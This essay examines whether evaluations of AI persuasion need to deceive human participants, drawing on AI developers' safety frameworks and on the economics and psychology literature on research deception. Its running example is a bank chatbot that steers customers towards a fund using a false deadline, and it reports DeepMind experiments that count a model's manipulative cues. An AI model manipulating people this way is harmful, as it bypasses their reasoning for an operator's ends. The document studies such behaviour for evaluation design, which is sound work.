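# Deceiving participants in evaluations of AI persuasion: is it needed for valid results?

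## What persuasion evaluations measure and what can be hidden from participants

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. The best-known examples concern biological weapons and cyberattacks. Others concern persuasion, which here means any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In a typical persuasion evaluation, researchers recruit people online, ask their opinion on a question, have them discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then ask their opinion again. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually around release. Academic groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run them.

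Researchers often hide something from participants, such as the fact that the chatbot is arguing for one side or that the charity it is collecting for does not exist. Experimental economists forbid deceiving participants, while psychologists allow it under certain conditions and expect researchers to explain it afterwards. People who test AI models have no settled rule. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes standards for evaluating manipulation by AI as still "nascent". Whether hiding information is necessary for valid results depends a good deal on what the results will be used for.

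### Who calls for these tests

In their safety frameworks, large AI developers name the capabilities they watch for and commit to safeguards if a model acquires them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats manipulation most formally. It sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the level in September 2025, and version 3.1 of April 2026 still labels it "exploratory".

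Before the first release of a new frontier model, DeepMind runs early warning evaluations and compares the evidence with an alert threshold, which the model should reach before it gets to the critical level. If a model reaches the threshold, DeepMind assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If it reaches the critical level, DeepMind can release it widely only after an internal governance body has reviewed a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough) and judged the remaining risk acceptable. An experiment on paid volunteers can therefore, at least on paper, delay a product's release. DeepMind does run such experiments, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes them as the foundation for testing models including Gemini 3 Pro.

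OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its framework. The first version tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria for inclusion, but did not say which of the five it fails. One criterion requires harm that people feel immediately or that nobody can feasibly remedy, and a gradual change in what voters or savers believe is a poor match for that. Google DeepMind makes a similar observation about slowness in its own framework, but it keeps the category and treats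 slowness as a reason for lighter security around the model.

Regulation has since brought attention back to manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can use to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that need particular attention. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explains that signatories must work out how each risk could arise in real settings. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation, quoted by the European Partnership for Democracy (2025), covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, where the targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

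OpenAI and Anthropic address this risk in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a very short section on harmful manipulation. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but not yet for this one, and it believes that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than model evaluations before release. Anthropic's main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It mentions manipulation only as part of what a developer should show, which is that its models are not inclined to manipulate users. However, Anthropic (2026) states on its transparency page that its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, does assess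 harmful manipulation.

All three companies therefore address manipulation, but only Google DeepMind sets a capability threshold for it in its main safety framework. If OpenAI is right about monitoring, there is less reason to experiment on people, and deceiving participants becomes a smaller problem. Monitoring can detect people who misuse a model for an influence campaign, but it is much worse at showing how far the model changed anyone's mind, because nobody randomly assigned the targets to hear from the model or not.

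### Persuasion, manipulation and the savings fund

Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that helps customers decide where to put their savings, and the operator has instructed it to steer them towards one product, the Harbour Fund. The chatbot is persuading customers if it truthfully tells them that Harbour charges lower fees than its rivals, but manipulating them if it warns that the offer closes at midnight when there is no deadline.

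Manipulation in this sense is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for example through false urgency or a concealed motive. The distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion comes from a 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues build on. In rational persuasion, the persuader's goals are transparent and the listener changes her mind only if the evidence survives her own scrutiny. Whether persuasion is manipulative depends on the process, so the midnight deadline is manipulative even if Harbour is the best fund on the market, because it hurries the customer into deciding without comparing fees. Whether she also ends up worse off depends on whether the trick works and whether the fund is bad for her.

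Regulators put more weight on the outcome. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically set out to cause significant harm, so every experiment of this kind measures a mild proxy for the harm the law covers, whether or not it deceives participants.

An evaluator of the savings chatbot could measure several things. One is its ability to change minds, which Akbulut and colleagues call efficacy. This is how much further people move towards Harbour after talking to the chatbot than after reading static information about the funds. Another is its propensity to manipulate, which is how often it uses false deadlines, guilt or fear, whether or not it was instructed to. Researchers measure this by counting manipulative cues in the transcripts. In the DeepMind experiments,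 the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict success, so a model that often tries to manipulate people is not necessarily persuasive.

The chatbot's effect in the world depends on facts that no transcript contains, such as how many banks install it and whether customers trust it or read a newspaper column warning them against it. King rightly cautions, in discussing DeepMind's results, that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

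Akbulut and colleagues doubt that having a model manipulate a simulated customer can fully replace tests with human participants. They argue that manipulation succeeds only if an actual person changes her view, and that a test with simulated users is only as good as the simulation. Researchers may be able to measure a model's propensity to manipulate without recruiting anyone, but if Akbulut and colleagues are right, measuring its efficacy requires human participants, and researchers have to decide what to tell them.

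### What could make a result invalid

People who defend deceiving participants usually appeal to validity, a word that covers several different concerns. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commits developers to internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in their evaluations. Construct validity matters at least as much in persuasion evaluations.

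A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Suppose researchers run what they call a test of manipulation and report that the chatbot moved a fifth of participants into Harbour. If most of them moved because the fees really were lower, the researchers have mostly measured honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to ordinary arguments as well as manipulative ones.

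A study has internal validity if the thing the researchers varied caused the difference they found. Suppose one group talks to the chatbot, another reads a leaflet, and the first group ends up keener on Harbour. Some people in the first group may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would be persuaded, and answered accordingly. A change in answers caused by participants' guesses about what the researcher wants is called a demand effect. If it is larger in the chatbot group than in the leaflet group, it makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it is.

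External validity is whether a result holds outside the study, with other people and in ordinary settings. Participants in the DeepMind experiments had to exchange at least five turns with the model, whereas a bank customer can close the chat window after one. Requiring people to have a conversation they could otherwise avoid (forced exposure) may overstate what the chatbot would achieve on a real website, even if the researchers are honest about the study's purpose.

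Researchers who argue for hiding something from participants should specify which kind of validity it protects. Hiding which fund the researchers care about mainly protects internal validity by guarding against demand effects. Hiding that the chatbot has any agenda is usually defended on grounds of construct validity, because a study that disclosed the agenda would no longer be testing manipulation. Hiding the whole study protects external validity, since customers who do not know they are being watched behave as they normally would.

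### Five things researchers can hide

Researchers can also hide information from participants in two ways. They can make a misstatement, which tells participants something false about the study, or they can withhold something true without saying anything false. Here is how each would look in a test of the savings chatbot.

| What participants do not know | By withholding | By misstatement |
|---|---|---|
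| That it is a study | The bank lets researchers vary the chatbot's instructions and record what customers choose, and does not mention it. | A notice on the page promises that nobody uses these conversations for research. |
| That their partner is an AI | Participants chat with "Sam", and the instructions leave open who or what Sam is. | The instructions introduce Sam as a human adviser. |
| That the AI aims to persuade | The instructions read: "You will discuss three savings funds with a chatbot." | The instructions add that the chatbot gives neutral information. |
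| Which option it favours | Participants know that the chatbot will promote one of the three funds, but not which. | The researchers name a rival fund as the one it will promote. |
| That the stakes or organisations are invented | The funds have names and fees, and nobody mentions whether they exist. | The researchers promise a bonus that depends on the chosen fund's returns, then pay everyone the same. |

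The top row covers covert field studies, in which people do not know they are being tested and so cannot have agreed to take part. The lower rows allow a kind of consent, because someone can knowingly join a study without knowing the chatbot's aim. The DeepMind experiments, with 10,101 participants, were of this kind. The model had a hidden aim, which participants did not know about during the conversation, and the researchers explained the study in a debriefing afterward.

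Researchers can tell participants that a chatbot is trying to persuade them without saying which option it favours. A participant who knows this is on guard in a general way, and she will probably also work out which option it is. A chatbot that keeps returning to the merits of Harbour reveals its preference by the third message, even if the instructions left it out. Asking participants afterwards what they had guessed is therefore useful, because the wording of the instructions is a poor guide to what they believed.

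Withholding information is often milder than misstating it, but it still misleads people who arrive with an assumption that the researchers know to be wrong. Customers assume that their bank's website is not an experiment. Most people who chat with a "Sam" at a bank will probably picture a person, and most people who read a table of fees will suppose that the fund exists. Akbulut and colleagues describe deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, which researchers can do by staying silent as well as by lying. By this definition, researchers who set out to mislead participants are doing on a small scale what the evaluation is supposed to detect. The distinction between withholding and misstating still matters in practice, because rules about research often treat them differently.

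Testing a chatbot that lies does not by itself require researchers to deceive participants about the study. When the chatbot invents a midnight deadline, it makes a false claim about the fund, not about the study. The researchers could warn all participants beforehand that the chatbot may make untrue claims, and still leave the deadline in.

### The argument for deception

The case for hiding the chatbot's aim can be put in four steps.

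1. Manipulation works partly through concealment.
2. People who know a persuader's aim respond differently from people who do not.
3. So a test that discloses the aim measures something other than manipulation as people would ordinarily meet it.
4. No open design can recover the missing measurement.

If all four claims hold, a valid evaluation of manipulation has to deceive its participants, or at least withhold something important from them. Defenders of deception tend to state the first three claims and assume the fourth. Without the fourth, the argument shows only that a naive open test is flawed.

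Step 1 is partly a matter of definition, since on the account above rational persuasion has transparent goals and manipulation undermines transparency. But the definition does not establish how much of the chatbot's success depends on concealment. A false deadline might hurry a customer even if she knows the chatbot is there to sell Harbour, whereas pretending to be neutral presumably stops working once she knows. Evidence on this step would come from experiments that test each tactic separately, keeping the chatbot's messages the same but revealing the motive behind them.

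For step 2, the obvious experiment is to tell a random half of participants the aim, tell the other half nothing, and compare how much each group's answers change. Forewarning, which means telling people that someone will try to persuade them, could make them resist persuasion, could make them reject a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted on its merits, or could have little effect. It also matters whether any difference is in what people believe or only in what they report to a researcher whose purpose they now know. Giving participants a choice with real money at stake helps distinguish the two.

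Step 3 depends on how much disclosure changes the chatbot's effect and on the setting being studied. Suppose disclosure reduces the effect by a tenth. An evaluator can accept that when testing whether a new model is more manipulative than the last one, provided the reduction is about the same for both, but may not be able to when deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. The setting matters because many real persuaders do not hide what they want. Bank customers may well suspect that the bank's chatbot favors the bank's own funds, and if so, participants who know the chatbot's aim resemble real customers more closely than participants who believe it is neutral. Surveys of what users assume about such systems would provide direct evidence on this.

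Testing step 4 requires comparing study designs. For instance, researchers could ask some participants to agree before the study that they may be misled about some of it (advance consent to deception), then check whether the results match those from people who gave no such agreement. If they match, step 4 fails, and so does the conclusion.

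## The ban on deception in economics and tests of its rationale

Deceiving participants might improve a study's results but harm later studies that recruit the same people. Experimental economists have worried about this for half a century, and it is the main reason they forbid deception. If they are right, an AI developer that misleads a few thousand people about a chatbot's aim harms the research of everyone else who recruits those people, including whoever tests the next model.

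### Where the norm came from

Economists usually trace the norm against deception to Sidney Siegel, a psychologist and statistician active in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy recounts Siegel's 1964 warning that students knew the psychologist's "hoax" so well that they might not believe a researcher who promised to pay them after the session. Economists need participants to believe such promises because they test theories of choice by attaching money to the options. A participant who doubts that the money is real does not face the choice that the theory describes.

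Vernon Smith, who named Siegel as his inspiration, argued against deception in 1976, and Charles Plott helped make avoiding it standard practice. The economist David Cooper later asked Plott and others how the norm began. They recalled it growing out of Plott's early papers on public choice and Smith's on markets, with no founding moment. Both men wanted control over their experiments, and they also wanted to look different from psychologists in order to convince economic theorists. Gneezy hopes that the second motive matters less now.

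The field's leading journal, *Experimental Economics*, does not consider papers that use deception. Hersch (2015), in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception*, points out that the preface to the journal's first issue, in 1998, asked only that authors explain any deception carefully. Referees and funders turned this request into a ban. Hersch cites a survey by Michał Krawczyk in which 60% of the economists had reviewed at least one paper they considered deceptive. Of these, 33% would always recommend rejecting such a paper, 52% would treat the deception as a major weakness, and 15% would give it little weight. Tim Cason, a former editor of the journal, told Gneezy half-jokingly that he might publish a deceptive paper but would then reject any later paper from the same lab.

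In practice the ban applies much more to false statements than to withholding information. Most experimental economists think researchers may keep quiet about their hypotheses or about what other groups are doing. They also make an exception for audit studies, in which researchers pose as car buyers or job applicants to detect discrimination. These researchers lie to people who never agreed to take part, and they waste salespeople's working time. Gneezy reasonably asks why a different ethical code should apply to them.

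### The pool argument and the ethical argument

Smith wrote in 2017 that his real reason for rejecting deception was that it is immoral. This differs from the argument that deception harms future studies because participants stop believing researchers. Gneezy gives an example that separates the two. A researcher promises to toss a coin and pay $10 for heads and nothing for tails, then skips the toss and pays everyone $10. Nobody loses money, but the researcher has still done wrong if lying to participants is wrong in itself. Under the argument about future studies, the lie does no harm until somebody finds out.

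The two arguments also conflict on debriefing. On the ethical view, a researcher who has deceived participants should at least tell them afterwards, but on the other view, telling them is what causes the damage. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) note in *The Costs of Deception* that psychologists' well-meant duty to debrief can backfire in this way.

The argument about future studies is that credible instructions are a public good: everyone who recruits from a participant pool benefits when participants believe what they read. A researcher who deceives participants gets a publication, but the resulting loss of trust harms everyone who uses the pool. Researchers who consider only the harm to themselves will therefore deceive too often.

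Hersch uses the dictator game to explain how the damage would occur. In this game, which economists use to study generosity, one player receives $10 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Economists can infer her motives from her choice only if they know what she believes. If she suspects that the stranger does not exist, she will keep the money for reasons unrelated to selfishness, but the researcher will see only that she kept it. She might have grounds for suspicion. In 1984 the economists Oliver Kim and Mark Walker told five participants that exactly 100 people were taking part, because paying 100 people would have cost too much.

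Hersch adds that if the argument justifies banning misstatements, it also justifies banning misleading omissions, a conclusion economists tend to resist. A participant who learns that a researcher let her believe something untrue by staying silent has much the same reason to doubt the next researcher as one who was told a lie. Economists who ban only misstatements are therefore inconsistent. This seems right, and it matters for tests of AI because an evaluator can hide a chatbot's aim without writing anything false.

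Unlike the ethical argument, the public-good argument depends on facts that researchers can check. It needs all of the following:

1. People who learn that a researcher deceived them become more suspicious of other researchers, or stop volunteering.
2. As a result, the participants in later studies behave differently.
3. The difference is large enough to distort what those studies find.

### What deceived participants do next

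The most direct test is *To deceive or not to deceive* (Jamison, Karlan and Schechter, 2008). The researchers recruited 261 people, mostly students, at a laboratory in Berkeley whose main participant pool was free of deception. Everyone played a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the researchers triple it, and the recipient decides how much to return. In half of the sessions, 132 participants played each other. In the other half, 129 participants believed they were playing each other but actually faced a computer program built to imitate earlier players. The researchers told this second group the truth while they waited for their cheques.

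Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to an apparently unrelated study and offered an extra $10. Of the participants who had not been deceived, 58% came back, compared with 51% of those who had. This gap could easily be due to chance. Given the paper's standard errors, deception might have lowered the return rate by as much as 19 percentage points or raised it by as much as five. Among women, 66% of those not deceived and 43% of those deceived returned, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Deceived men were, if anything, more likely to return than other men. Among participants whose earnings were determined by the low-paying final round, 40% of the deceived came back, compared with 62% of the others, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

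The researchers expected people who had once been fooled by a computer to suspect they were playing with another one, and so to give less in a dictator game and cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does). Neither effect appeared in the sample as a whole. Deceived participants kept an average of $14.92 of their $20, compared with $14.58 for the others, and 68% of them betrayed their partner, compared with 65% of the others.

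A difference did appear in the task where the researchers had expected none, a series of choices between safer and riskier lotteries that involved no partner. Nine of the 65 deceived participants made contradictory choices, compared with two of the other 77. Jamison and colleagues suggest that the deceived participants no longer took the research seriously. That may be so, but they devised this explanation after seeing the data, and only eleven participants in total made contradictory choices.

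Jamison and colleagues report that when they discussed these results with economists and psychologists, both groups thought the data supported what they already believed. Researchers have continued to interpret the results differently. Gneezy writes that significantly fewer people returned after being deceived, while Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, correctly cite the same experiment as finding no overall difference in return.

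Jamison and colleagues also lost 45% of their participants between the two rounds, so they could not tell whether deception had changed people's behaviour or changed which people came back. Davide Barrera and Brent Simpson ran a similar experiment in a social psychology lab in 2012 to address this problem, and lost only 8%, according to Rahwan and colleagues. Deception affected what participants believed about researchers' use of deception, but not how they behaved in the later study. This experiment is the better test of whether deception changes an individual's behaviour, but a poor test of whether it drives people away, since hardly anyone had the chance to drop out.

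Max Krasnow and colleagues instead ran a study without deception, described in Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*. They recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools, had them play several games about dividing money, and asked how suspicious they were and whether researchers had deceived them before. People who had been deceived before were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people played no differently from trusting ones. In a Bayesian analysis, the data made it more than 30 times more likely that suspicion had no effect than that it had one.

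If the public-good argument is right and deception damages a pool, people in pools that allow it should be warier. They volunteered suspicions at about the same rate as people in economics pools. When the researchers asked directly, the psychology pool was the most suspicious, but the online pools, which usually allow deception, were the least. An important gap in this evidence is that it excludes anyone who resented deception enough to leave a pool.

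Ortmann and Hertwig, who defend the ban, reviewed decades of earlier psychological research. Their evidence that deception makes participants suspicious is fairly strong. In a survey of 255 psychology students, experiencing deception once was enough to make students expect more of it. They also cite a review of conformity experiments, which test whether people will go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. About 10% of participants reported being suspicious until the mid-1960s, compared with 40% to 60% between 1967 and 1973. The later period followed a decade in which deception had become about three times as common in the leading social psychology journal.

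Suspicious participants also behaved differently in these experiments. They conformed less than others in 10 of 14 studies and did not differ significantly in the other four. These results do not establish that suspicion reduced conformity, because suspicion was not assigned at random. Independent-minded people may be both quicker to suspect a trick and less likely to follow a group. Participants who refused to go along with the group also have a motive to say afterwards that they had recognised the deception.

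Ortmann and Hertwig found little evidence that deception affects people who have only heard about it, apart from one alarming anecdote. When a participant in an experiment had a real epileptic seizure, three of the five others present wondered whether the researchers had staged it. The most suspicious of them had begun studying psychology at school.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as damage. Most of these researchers, with Krasnow and colleagues the main exception, agree that being deceived makes people more suspicious, but they disagree about whether suspicion changes behaviour. Ortmann and Hertwig treat suspicion as a warning that experimenters are losing experimental control, whereas researchers on the other side want evidence that this loss actually occurs. The effect on suspicion also has limits. According to the abstract of *Exploring the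 Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, false instructions and false feedback did not reduce participants' trust in psychological researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter was detrimental.

The kind of task probably explains more. In a conformity experiment, the participant feels pressure because she believes the other people are giving honest answers. If she suspects they are actors, the pressure disappears, and so does the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Other tasks do not depend on such a belief. Rahwan and colleagues gave more than 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a chance to earn a small sum by misreporting a coin flip or die roll. Workers with a history of being deceived were more suspicious but no more or less honest. That makes sense, since a worker who doubts the stated purpose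 of the study can still earn the 50 cents by lying.

Persuasion experiments look more like conformity experiments in this respect, because the evaluator is partly measuring whether participants trust the chatbot. Participants who have learned in a debriefing that one apparently neutral chatbot had a hidden aim have a specific reason to distrust the next one. In support of this, Ortmann and Hertwig found some evidence that past deception has more effect when the new study resembles the old one. So people who test persuasive AI can take little reassurance from the results of money games and coin flips.

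Rahwan and colleagues also found that workers whom researchers had deceived before were 13 percentage points more likely to identify the study's stated purpose correctly, and spent 13 seconds on the debriefing page, compared with eight for other workers. More careful reading is harmless, or even welcome, in a coin-flip task like theirs, but it would change the result of a test of whether a chatbot can get people to accept a bad argument.

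Finally, researchers may be measuring suspicion badly. They normally ask participants at the end whether they suspected anything, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* describes such questions as unverified. Participants also hide what they know. In experiments from 1973 that Ortmann and Hertwig cite, a confederate told participants about the study in advance, and 30% to 80% of them, depending on the condition, later denied having heard anything. If many suspicious participants are counted as trusting, comparing the two groups will tend to show no difference even when suspicion matters. This weakens the result from Krasnow and colleagues, who relied on participants' own reports of suspicion, but not the one from Barrera and Simpson, who compared participants they had deceived with participants they had not.

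### What researchers and participants think of the ban

In 2018 Gary Charness, Anya Samek and Jeroen van de Ven surveyed experimental economists around the world and received 788 responses. In 2020 they put similar questions to 445 students from the participant pools of three economics labs, two in the United States and one in Britain. They described seven practices, without defining deception, and asked people to rate each from 1 to 7 on how deceptive it was, and on how appropriate it would be if the research question was important and there was no other good way to answer it. These are the average ratings for the four practices closest to those in AI persuasion tests.

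| Practice | Deceptive: researchers | Deceptive: students | Appropriate if no alternative: researchers | Appropriate if no alternative: students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off actors or computers as ordinary participants | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Relying on participants to misread the instructions | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Running a field experiment without telling people they are in one | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
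| Using people's answers in a way they were not told about | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Economists are more flexible about deception than their journals' rules. For most of the seven practices, over 40% of economists gave a 6 or 7 for appropriateness when no alternative exists. The share was only about 20% for disguised actors or computers and for instructions designed to mislead.

Economists were most troubled by a computer posing as a person and fairly unconcerned about experimenting on people without their knowledge. Students objected less than economists did to the disguised computer and more to the secret experiment. If participants' own views should count, covert field studies of AI persuasion seem worse than economists would judge them to be, and using an AI partner posing as a person in a study that people have agreed to join seems better. But students had no reason to consider the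 harm to other researchers when they gave these ratings, and economists say that harm is what they care about.

The students' answers about the ban pose a problem for its defenders. The ban is meant to protect economists' reputation for honesty among participants, but only 27% of the students knew that their lab prohibited deception. Asked how often the lab deceived people, 21% said never, while 23% chose 5 or higher on a scale where 7 meant very often. Students who did not know about the ban may still have believed their instructions, since people often trust a researcher without knowing the rules she works under. However, many students already lacked confidence in the lab's honesty, so it is hard to argue that one more deceptive study would destroy their trust.

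A quarter of the students said they would take part less often in a lab's studies if they knew it had deceived them. The true share may be higher, because students who had already quit in annoyance were less likely to answer the lab's survey.

### Cooper's conditions and a test of persuasive AI

Cooper thinks a total ban is too strict. In 2014 he proposed that economists could allow deception in a study that meets four conditions:

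1. It does not harm participants more than an ordinary economics experiment would.
2. It would be prohibitively difficult to run without deception.
3. The researchers debrief participants adequately.
4. It is valuable enough to justify the potential costs of the deception.

In the savings chatbot example, researchers could invent three funds and ask volunteers to discuss them with the chatbot, without mentioning that it will promote the Harbour Fund. This easily meets the condition on harm, because the worst likely outcome is that someone leaves with a mistaken opinion of a fund that does not exist. If the researchers used real pension products or real medical advice, a participant might act on what she heard. The harm in an ordinary economics experiment ends when the participant collects her payment, but a participant who has been persuaded still holds her changed opinion after she leaves.

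Whether a study would be too difficult without deception depends on its research question. Researchers can tell participants that the chatbot will argue for a position and still test whether its arguments persuade them. But they can't disclose this if they want to test whether the chatbot is more persuasive when it pretends to be neutral.

Debriefing is harder online than in a lab, because participants can leave by closing the browser window. The review *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* covers 157 online studies of prosocial behaviour, 42 of which gave participants false information. It found no sign that any of the 42 had a safeguard to ensure that dropouts learned the truth. When contacted, 56% of the researchers responsible replied, and all who replied confirmed that dropouts had received no debriefing. Someone who leaves a persuasion test early may already have been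 persuaded. Researchers can fix this by sending the debriefing through the recruitment platform to everyone who started, and an evaluation that does not do so fails Cooper's third condition.

The fourth condition requires a value judgement, and the developer is badly placed to make it. Ortmann and Hertwig blame the frequency of deception in psychology on researchers who weigh their own benefits against harm to others. An AI company that wants to release a model is in a similar position, with more money at stake. The case for deception is strongest when a test's result could change a decision, as when it tests whether a model has reached the alert threshold in Google DeepMind's framework. If a test will not affect release or safeguards whatever it finds, there is much less benefit to weigh against the harm to the participant pool.

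### Shared pools online

The economists' ban was always somewhat fragile, because psychologists on the same campus were deceiving the same students. In 1979 Plott and David Grether suggested that participants could tell the two kinds of experiment apart and would distrust only the psychologists. Labs could also keep separate lists of participants, as the Berkeley lab did with one list for experiments without deception and another for the rest. When it allowed a researcher to deceive someone on the first list, it moved that person to the second.

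Neither solution works well online. Gneezy argues that a person who completes studies from many disciplines on one website is unlikely to know which researchers follow which rules. Many participants have also been exposed to deception already. When Rahwan and colleagues asked 1,209 Mechanical Turk workers in 2021, only 11% reported no experience of it.

Prolific, an online platform where researchers recruit paid participants, explicitly allows deception. Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?* says researchers may mislead people about a study's purpose or specific elements of it, for example by telling participants that they are interacting with another participant when their partner is really an AI. These researchers must use a screening question, so that the study reaches only people who have said they "would be comfortable to take part in such a study". According to Prolific's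 *What are deception studies?*, participants cannot tell beforehand which studies involve deception, and they receive a debriefing at the end.

The screening question resembles Berkeley's two lists. In principle, economists could recruit only people who declined to take part in deceptive studies. If everyone obeys the rule, these people should never have encountered deception on Prolific, but they would be an unusual pool because they all object to being misled. Everyone else has agreed to occasional deception without knowing when it will happen, so they have reason to wonder about every study, including those that don't deceive anyone.

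Prolific's guidance also tells participants that some bonus payments may not be real, though it says researchers should use fictitious bonuses only when necessary. Siegel worried about this possibility in 1964. Even when an economist truthfully promises a bonus on Prolific, the platform has told participants that some bonuses may be fictitious.

In the first experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, which began in 2017, 17% of the online participants suspected some kind of deception and 4% suspected that the stated purpose was false. These figures are low, but like those from Krasnow and colleagues, they date from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chat programs were fairly crude then, but today's participants have probably used a fluent one, so older suspicion rates are a poor guide to how many people now think that "another participant" is an AI.

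Honest researchers have the most to lose from this doubt. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a human, and truthfully tells half of the participants that they will talk to a person. If many of them do not believe it, the comparison is spoiled even though the evaluator has deceived nobody. This problem does not arise in a test where participants know they are talking to an AI, but they may still suspect that the AI has a hidden aim.

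Gneezy concludes that economists should keep the strict ban in their physical labs and relax it online, where they would still avoid outright lies but tolerate some misleading omissions. He describes this approach as "If you can't beat them, join them." He is right that one discipline's restraint achieves little in a participant pool it shares with others, but this does not show that further deception online is harmless. The usual remedy for overuse of a shared resource is a limit that binds all its users, which here would be a rule set by the platform. Gneezy also raises the possibility of an online lab with strict rules that every participant knows.

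AI developers have a more selfish reason to care. Some of the people Google DeepMind debriefed after its experiments may well take part in tests of later models. If participants grow warier from one test to the next, a new model could get the same score as its predecessor despite being more manipulative. An evaluator can exclude people who took part in its own earlier tests, but it usually cannot tell who took part in another company's.

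## Psychology's practice of deceiving and debriefing, and the rules that permit it

Psychologists, unlike economists, let researchers deceive participants, and they rely on debriefing to undo the effects of the deception. Someone misled in a persuasion test loses little if debriefing works, but if it fails, an AI company that has persuaded a few thousand people of something false will have left them believing it. Psychologists have been testing whether debriefing works since the 1970s.

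### Milgram, Baumrind and Kelman

In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, advertised for men to take part in a study of memory. The experimenter ordered each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The other man was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the version published in 1963, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts, many of them in visible distress. If they had known that nobody was being hurt, their obedience would not have shown whether people will hurt someone when ordered to. *Chapter 4* of a Dalhousie University textbook still uses Milgram's question as an example of one that is difficult or impossible to answer without deception.

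Diana Baumrind, a developmental psychologist, criticized Milgram's study in 1964. She argued that volunteers come to a laboratory ready to trust and obey the experimenter, and that Milgram had exploited this. She warned that participants might think worse of themselves afterwards or find it harder to trust people in authority, and she doubted that a friendly talk at the end would undo the damage. Milgram replied with a follow-up survey in which 84% of participants said they were glad to have taken part and about 1% said they were sorry.

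The survey does not settle the matter, because a man who has obeyed an order to hurt someone has reason to tell himself that it was worthwhile. Milgram's debriefing was also worse than he implied. Gina Perry, a psychologist who later studied his archive, found that many participants left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake. Even after a perfect debriefing, a volunteer who learned that he had not hurt anyone would still know that he had been willing to.

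Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, worried more about how deception would affect later research. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, quote his 1967 warning that participants would grow distrustful, so that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes". Economists have the same worry about participant pools, but Kelman did not want a ban. He thought many important problems could not be studied without deception, at least with the methods of his day. He urged psychologists to deceive people less often, get better at repairing the effects, and look for other methods.

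Psychologists took some time to follow this advice. According to counts that Hertwig and Ortmann collected, deception peaked at 73% of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 1978, fell to about 30% in 1989, and then levelled off at between a third and two fifths. In a second leading journal, 53% of the studies published in 2002 used deception. By then, researchers had largely replaced the accomplices and secret experiments typical of the classic studies with tricks such as bogus devices.

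Hertwig and Ortmann describe two usual reasons for deceiving participants. One is to create situations that seldom arise naturally, such as a medical emergency in front of bystanders. The other is to keep participants from behaving better than they otherwise would because they know what the researcher is watching for. The second reason applies to persuasion tests, because someone who knows that a study measures how easily a chatbot can fool her has an obvious motive not to be fooled.

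### What the American Psychological Association requires

The American Psychological Association (APA) regulates deception in two standards of its Ethics Code. Standard 8.07 sets the following conditions:

- Psychologists may deceive participants only if they have determined that the study's significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value justifies it, and that no effective alternative without deception is feasible.
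- They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
- They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

The condition about alternatives is the fourth step of the argument for deception, that no open design can recover the missing measurement. Under the standard, psychologists have to establish this before they deceive anyone. Athabasca University's *Principle E* sensibly suggests checking it with a pilot study that uses a less deceptive procedure, to find out how much deception the study needs. For the savings chatbot, the pilot would compare people who know its aim with people who do not, before a full study hides the aim from everyone.

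If data collection takes four months, a psychologist can comply with the timing rule while leaving the first participants misled for four months. That does little harm when the study is about a coin flip, but a participant in a persuasion study may act on her new belief before she is debriefed.

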